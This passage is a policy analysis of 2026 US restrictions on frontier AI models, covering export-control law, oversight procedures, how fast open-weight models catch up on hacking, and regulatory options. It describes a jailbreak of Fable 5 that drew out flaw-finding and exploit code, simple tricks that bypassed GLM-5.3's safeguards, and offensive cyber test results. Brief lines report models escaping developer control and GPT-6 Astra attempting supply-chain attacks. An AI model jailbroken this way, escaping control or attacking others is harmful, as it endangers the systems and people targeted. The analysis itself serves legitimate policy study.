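In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. By the end of June it could offer its strongest model only to organisations that the US government had cleared. Officials had combined a voluntary review programme with an export-control order against Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI, without any new law from Congress.

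### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three steps:

1. The National Security Agency decides, with its classified hacking tests, whether a model is covered.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

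In the order as published in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else gets it.

The order presented early access as a way to protect critical infrastructure. It directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies could coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

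The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that agencies had to pay for the new work from existing budgets. Participation was voluntary, so a developer could decline and officials might never see its model. The agencies had until 1 August to settle the details, and both Anthropic and OpenAI launched major models before then.

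### Fable 5 and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "safe for general use" and offered it to the public with filters that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to Glasswing members.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

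Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, although in principle it could have kept serving Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that requests also reach a model through customers' own software and automated agents. Anthropic would have needed its customers to work out which of their staff were behind each request.

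### How an export rule came to cover an online service

The Commerce Department normally publishes a list of the goods and technologies that need an export licence. It can also notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public notice or comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

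Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Commerce cited. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it knew of no precedent for using this power against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

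Commerce had also never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Even the abandoned Framework for AI Diffusion had controlled only a model's weights, but under the letter, using a model over the internet counted as an export.

Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and a typical example is giving a foreign engineer the source code of a controlled program. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. Doing so also contradicted the advice on remote computing that the Commerce Department had given since 2009, and the House's bill on remote access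 suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked the power.

The rule on deemed exports leaves out compiled software, even though skilled programmers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could argue that access to a model is similar to release because distillation is possible. But if the chance of laborious copying doesn't make compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

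Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, suggests a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis at least plausible. But his argument works best for dangerous answers, and the letter restricted the two models as a whole. Justifying a total ban would require evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

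No court had ruled on these questions by the time the order ended. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The department's November rule on rented chips is easier to defend legally because it licenses the chips themselves.

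### Whether the flaw justified the order

Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards, and gain access to the full hacking ability of Mythos. The evidence came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

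David Sacks, who still co-led Trump's council of technology advisers, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. When it tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of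 hacking abilities.

Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Two days after the order, dozens of them wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

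Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is, because a method that gets past the filters on easy code might also work on harder code, where Fable 5 is much better than Haiku. Anthropic had set its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, and it says the technique unlocked only these. It also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

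The public evidence therefore supports an urgent repair but not a worldwide shutdown. The nationality rule also fit the problem poorly. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order would have allowed Americans access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

An existing feud between the government and Anthropic made it harder to judge the government's motives. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration and could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extremely hawkish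 about security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon. Amazon had little reason to harm a company it had invested in, so the concern was probably genuine at the start, even if the feud affected how officials responded.

### The limited releases and the return of Fable 5

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that it allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Foreign employees of Anthropic and of the roughly 100 cleared organisations could also use the model.

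Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes some sense if jailbreaks were the main concern, because Mythos 5 went to known organisations, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

OpenAI announced its own limited release the same day. It covered the whole GPT-5.6 series, including the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had received only a request, so it could in theory have refused. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. That is plausible, since officials had shut down a rival's product two weeks earlier. OpenAI gave a more practical reason, saying a limited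 launch was the best route to a wide release within weeks, and the wide release came after twelve days.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security problems proactively. In its own announcement, the company promised the government:

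- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks
- staff and computing power for joint research

These promises resemble licence conditions, but they came out of private talks with one company. Anthropic itself asked for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. Officials might have disagreed, but an agreed scale would at least have given both sides the same criteria for judging the technique.

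### Who counted as a trusted partner

The government's role in choosing customers grew in July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government for its top security tier later confirmed part of this reporting.

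It was never clear what made an organisation a trusted partner. In the executive order, the term meant an organisation that the developer and the government had chosen together. In Lutnick's letter, it meant one that Commerce had exempted from the licence requirement. OpenAI used it for customers whose names it had shared with officials.

The lists of approved organisations also differed. Glasswing had members from abroad, but the clearance of 26 June covered only US organisations, so a foreign bank could be Anthropic's partner without having US government clearance. OpenAI's list for Sol was only about a fifth as long as the list for Mythos 5, even though Sol had not managed a complete browser attack in OpenAI's tests. The criteria were not published, so a company cleared for one model couldn't tell whether it would be cleared for the next.

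### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework for reviewing models was finished and said there would be a meeting with industry the next day, but did not say what the framework contained (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

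Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. By early September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the text. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner noted that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. They also could not confirm a reported exemption for open-weight models, which would matter a great deal because the release of a model's weights can't be reversed.

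The government has good reason to keep some of this secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. But attackers would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, who makes the decision or the rules for choosing partners.

The secrecy also makes later releases hard to assess. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber at first. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available to individual subscribers and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. No public record shows whether officials reviewed Fable 5.2 before its release or asked for changes. There has not been another public clash, which could mean that the review process works well or that developers now give way to officials in private before they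 announce anything.

### What an accountable process needs

A person or company that loses access to a model because of a government decision should be able to find out who made it, under what law and why, and to challenge it. Otherwise, as the Center for American Progress points out, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they did anything like this, but with no published criteria or list, the public would have trouble finding out if they had.

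The table sets out seven requirements for such a process and compares the US restrictions with the European Union's AI Act. The judgements are rough, and the comparison is imperfect because the Act regulates developers and doesn't involve officials in choosing customers.

| Requirement | United States, 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Disputed | Yes |
| Published criteria | No | Yes, for which models are covered |
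| Deadlines | Only for the first review | For developers more than for officials |
| Written reasons | Very few | Yes |
| Appeal | Weak | Yes, to the EU courts |
| Expiry | No published date | Not automatic |
| Outside review | Not required | Partly |

Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a law to create a compulsory permit system, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt without one. The government avoids this problem by making a request, because a company that agrees has no order to challenge in court. By contrast, the AI Act gives the European Commission its powers over models.

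Support in the United States for such a power is broader than the dispute over Fable 5 might suggest. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Congressman Ted Lieu wants a legal kill switch because models have escaped their developers' control and broken into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026)).

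**Criteria and deadlines.** The AI Act sets a compute threshold and lists the other factors the Commission may use to designate a model, such as its number of users, so a developer can estimate in advance whether the rules will apply. Under the US order, the developer has to ask the government. The order's 30-day limit gives developers some certainty, but a model could then stay with trusted partners for months without breaking any deadline. A second time limit would fix that. The AI Act avoids the problem because developers don't need to wait for approval before release.

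**Reasons and appeal.** Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Under rules that the AI Act borrows from EU product-safety law, the Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the Commission can act first but must then hear from the company as soon as possible. The company can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

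Companies in the United States have much less protection. The executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An organisation that officials leave off a partner list has even less basis for a challenge, since it may never learn that anyone considered it.

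Written reasons would also have helped customers abroad. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate kill switch against them. Europeans would have found that easier to believe if the US government had explained the order.

US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns, but they set no date. The officials who had imposed the restrictions would also decide whether it had done so. The government researchers who tested Fable 5's safeguards also work for the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The AI Act provides better for outside review, because a panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate it. But a restriction under the Act doesn't expire automatically, and a developer has to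 wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation.

The best defence of the US approach is its speed. Officials acted three days after Fable 5 came out and lifted the controls 18 days later, faster than most courts would have settled the matter. If attackers had really been using a dangerous jailbreak, a ten-day wait for comments would have been a serious mistake. The European powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how quickly the Commission would act. The quick settlement also depended on Anthropic's size and access to officials. Its latest funding round valued it at 965 billion dollars, and one of its co-founders negotiated with the commerce secretary in person. A small developer might have waited much longer.

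To hold officials accountable without slowing them down, Congress could let them restrict a model immediately for 14 days. The restriction would then end unless they gave written reasons and a judge or independent panel agreed to extend it. The reviewers could examine classified evidence in private. Officials could then publish a summary, along with the criteria for choosing partners and the number approved. Under this rule, the order against Anthropic would have expired on 26 June, the day Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for its partners. To keep Fable 5 offline for the remaining four days, officials would have had to convince a judge or panel that the jailbreak was as dangerous as they claimed.

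## How long a restriction lasts

A restriction can stop working while it is still in force. Once anyone can download an open-weight model that does the same work, attackers no longer need the restricted one. In the break-even rule, this is when harm under restriction rises to the level of harm under open access. In 2026, several groups measured how long this takes (the diffusion lag), mostly for hacking.

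### Kimi K3 and the simulated company network

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

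They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model must turn each flaw into an attack in stages: crash the program, read and write its memory, control what it does next, and run the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The last stage matters most, because an attacker who reaches it can take over the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on about 20.

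The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI had earlier tested Claude Mythos Preview. The network has about 20 machines, and the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the top US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

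AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this network. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 100 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so the lag on this task was just over three months.

That figure depends on a single successful run. A model with a one in twenty chance of success on each attempt would still succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Kimi K3's average was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February that averaged 16 steps, which would make the lag about five months. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 had not caught up with the best closed models.

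The network was also easier to attack than a real company's. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route to the goal. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular similarly found that the model was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks.

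### Other estimates of the lag

AISI usually estimates the lag by finding the closed model whose performance is closest to an open model's and counting the months between their releases. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, it found that on 70 short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on general ability as well as hacking.

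Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag on Epoch's separate hacking index for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one new simulated network in three of ten attempts, against two for Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With so few attempts, the two models are effectively level. Each successful attack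 by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

| Source | Open-weight model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
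| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | First completion of The Last Ones | Just over 3 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 on new networks | 5 to 6 months, to release of the weights |

CAISI's figures suggest that hacking skills spread faster than other abilities, while Epoch AI's suggest they spread slower. The choice of test seems to explain much of the difference between the estimates. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* put open models' lag behind the frontier at 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes by accident when its answers are in their data, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

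A government restricting a hacking model should therefore plan for the restriction to last about half a year, and possibly only three months. OpenAI's list lasted twelve days, well within that time. Anthropic, however, still limits direct access to Mythos 5, although anyone can now download a model that does as well on these networks. The hacking results don't show how long a restriction on help with biological weapons would last.

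### Cheaper training

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days, with each chip completing about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A year later, the same result would take a sixth of the operations, or about 1.67 × 10^25, and the developer would need

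(1.67 × 10^25) / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 5,400 chips.

After two years it would need about 900 chips. At $30,000 a chip, the cost falls from close to $1 billion to about $160 million, then to $27 million.

The rate is uncertain. If the compute needed halves only every eight months, the estimate used earlier, the developer would still need about 4,000 chips after two years, more than four times as many as at the faster rate. Both rates are averages over past progress, and the compute needed for a particular skill may fall much faster or slower. Some of the gains also come from methods that leading companies keep secret, so an outsider may not benefit from them straight away.

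Even the slower rate weakens chip controls over time. The US rule on rented chips applies from the capacity of about 760 H100s, which is far too little for a frontier training run today. At the sixfold rate, it would take a little over two years before 760 chips could reproduce the result of a 32,000-chip run, and at the slower rate about three and a half. Newer chips would shorten both periods because each one does more work. Officials would have to keep lowering this limit, as they would a compute threshold for licences.

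Running a model gets cheaper too. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it fits on three H200 chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and would need three full servers. Few criminals own such equipment, but many could rent it. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* records its August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with frontier models within a year. An attacker could then run the model without a cloud provider, which might have checked their identity.

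### Developers outside the restriction

Cheaper training ends a restriction only if someone publishes the resulting model. The open-weight models that AISI and CAISI tested in 2026 all came from Chinese companies, and US officials could not order those companies to withhold their weights. The restriction covered Anthropic and OpenAI, which were ahead, but not the developers following them.

Selling access to a model may also help competitors catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, as the US agencies allege, then selling access to Fable 5 helped create the model that reduced Anthropic's lead. Competitors can also work out the same methods independently.

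The lag therefore depends on the decisions of a few companies as well as on technology. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their best weights, it could lengthen considerably. They might stop, because publishing a model lets competitors sell the same service, and Beijing might come to regard strong hacking models as a danger to China too. But a government can't rely on this when designing a restriction, since any capable developer could end the longer lag with a single release.

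### The frontier also moves

Open-weight models can match last spring's closed models and still be well behind this winter's. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) covers tests on AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones. The network's designers reviewed its security and did not plant a route for the attacker (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

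AISI switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards for the test. The network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, no open-weight model tested so far has matched their result.

Scores on ExploitBench show a similar jump. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, about two months after Kimi K3 scored 32%. But GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the perfect score may overstate how well the model handles flaws it has not met before.

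The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With a lag of five and a half months, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as open ones at the old rate, and 2.3 times as long at the new rate.

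Defenders with the newest models can use this lead to find flaws before attackers with older models do. But the lead doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed the fixes, and attackers can work backwards from published fixes to find the flaws. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. A victim only had to open a web page for an attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

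Restricting the newest model would not have prevented that attack, but Mozilla could have done so by shipping each fix as soon as it was public. This supports Toner's case for adaptation.

The lead is also temporary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April.

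### Four ways to treat open-weight models

A government that restricts closed models has to decide whether to exempt open ones, delay their release, test them first or prohibit them.

Exempting open-weight models is the easiest option to administer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the US testing framework takes this approach. Users can still run a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change, and safety researchers can study it in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. But an exemption makes little sense alongside a strict rule for closed models, because a developer could avoid the rule by publishing its weights. A government that exempts open models should at least plan for everyone having them, by paying for repairs and helping small organisations install those repairs.

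Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while chosen security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have such tools too, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen.

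Two weeks is enough to find some problems in a model but not to protect the software it could attack. With Commey's baseline values, a two-week head start gives defenders less than a 10% chance of finishing in time, while six months gives them nearly 60%. A six-month legal delay would therefore be far more useful, but every developer close to the frontier would have to observe it, and defenders would need access to the model during the delay.

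Z.ai also added safeguards to GLM-5.3, including a system that screens risky requests and training to refuse malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which simple tricks got past these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison needs some caution because Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In any case, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

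Testing first means a developer must let officials examine a model before it publishes the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that this need not take long, since AISI and CAISI published their first results a week after launch and four days before the weights were due. But they had no power to stop the release, and a real scheme would need a rule for what happens when a model fails. Officials would have to test the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals trained away and good hacking software built around it. They would also have to leave a margin for improvements that others make later.

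The standard should depend on what people can already download. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is freely available, holding back a weaker American model protects nobody. The standard would then rise with each stronger release abroad, and might never restrict a domestic developer that stayed slightly behind. This is sensible but uncomfortable, because foreign companies would in effect set the standard.

European Union officials already have some of the powers they would need to restrict advanced AI. The AI Act exempts many open models from paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the order would stop new downloads from the developer but would not remove existing copies, so testing a model helps only if it happens before release.

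A prohibition would need the most enforcement. A government can forbid its own developers to publish models above some level of ability, although in the United States a developer could challenge the ban under the First Amendment, as Bernstein challenged the encryption rules. Foreign weights are harder to keep out. Officials would have to order download sites and cloud companies to remove them, and people could still share copies. GLM-5.3, for example, fits on an ordinary portable drive. The ban would mostly stop law-abiding users, while criminals and foreign governments kept their copies. Without China's agreement, the ban would not have prevented any of the releases in the table.

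Americans would also lose products they rely on. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The savings can be large. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

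The chairs called this trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative, but did not propose a general ban. Restricting contractors is practical because the government can check what they use, and it would reduce the damage if a model contained a hidden fault or its developer stopped supporting it. But attackers could still download the Chinese models. Building up American open models could shorten the diffusion lag further, since attackers could just as easily download an American open-weight model good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

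## Effects on competition, research and the concentration of power

Restricting AI changes which companies succeed, whether or not it stops any attacks. Rules that cost every developer the same amount burden the smallest most, and a delay before release shortens a developer's lead. Companies that know the rules or get a new model early gain an advantage over rivals. Customers abroad may switch to suppliers that face no restrictions.

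### What it costs to follow the rules

Much of the cost of a licence doesn't depend on a developer's size, because any developer would need lawyers, security staff and people to run tests. If these cost 20 million dollars a year, that would be about 0.03% of revenue for a developer earning 68 billion dollars, but 40% for one earning 50 million. The smaller developer could survive only if investors covered the cost.

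Published estimates are much lower, but they concern easier duties. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up the quality controls that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Maintaining the controls would cost about 71,400 euros a year. Even the highest figure is under 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of 50 million euros. But the study predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it didn't estimate the cost of protection against foreign spies. The burden of a training licence would therefore depend mostly on the level of security that officials demand, and much less on the paperwork.

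The cost of chips already keeps most companies away from the frontier. The chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost close to a billion dollars, so 20 million dollars for compliance adds only about 2%. If better algorithms cut the cost of chips needed to reach the same abilities sixfold each year, compliance would add about 12% after one year and 74% after two. If officials keep lowering a compute threshold to cover the same dangerous abilities, they also need to make compliance cheaper, or it could become a main obstacle for the smaller companies newly covered.

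### Evidence from the EU's privacy law

Economists have measured how another set of digital rules, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected small companies. The privacy law took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by about half.

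The apps that left had very few users, according to the University of Cambridge's *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, an abstract of a talk on the research. The missing newcomers probably mattered more, because nobody can reliably predict which new app will become popular. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number of successful new apps by more than 40%, so the law evidently discouraged apps that would have succeeded almost as much as the rest. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

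These figures may be too high. The research had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, so other changes in the store, such as Google's own removal of neglected apps, could explain part of the fall. The estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out any gain in privacy.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied market concentration more directly by tracking the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

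App makers are more like companies that build products on an AI model than companies that train one. The evidence is therefore a reason for caution about schemes like ControlAI's application licence, which could cover thousands of software companies. It is less relevant to a training licence, because the market has only a handful of frontier developers and doesn't have thousands of small entrants to lose.

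### Delays and unpublished rules

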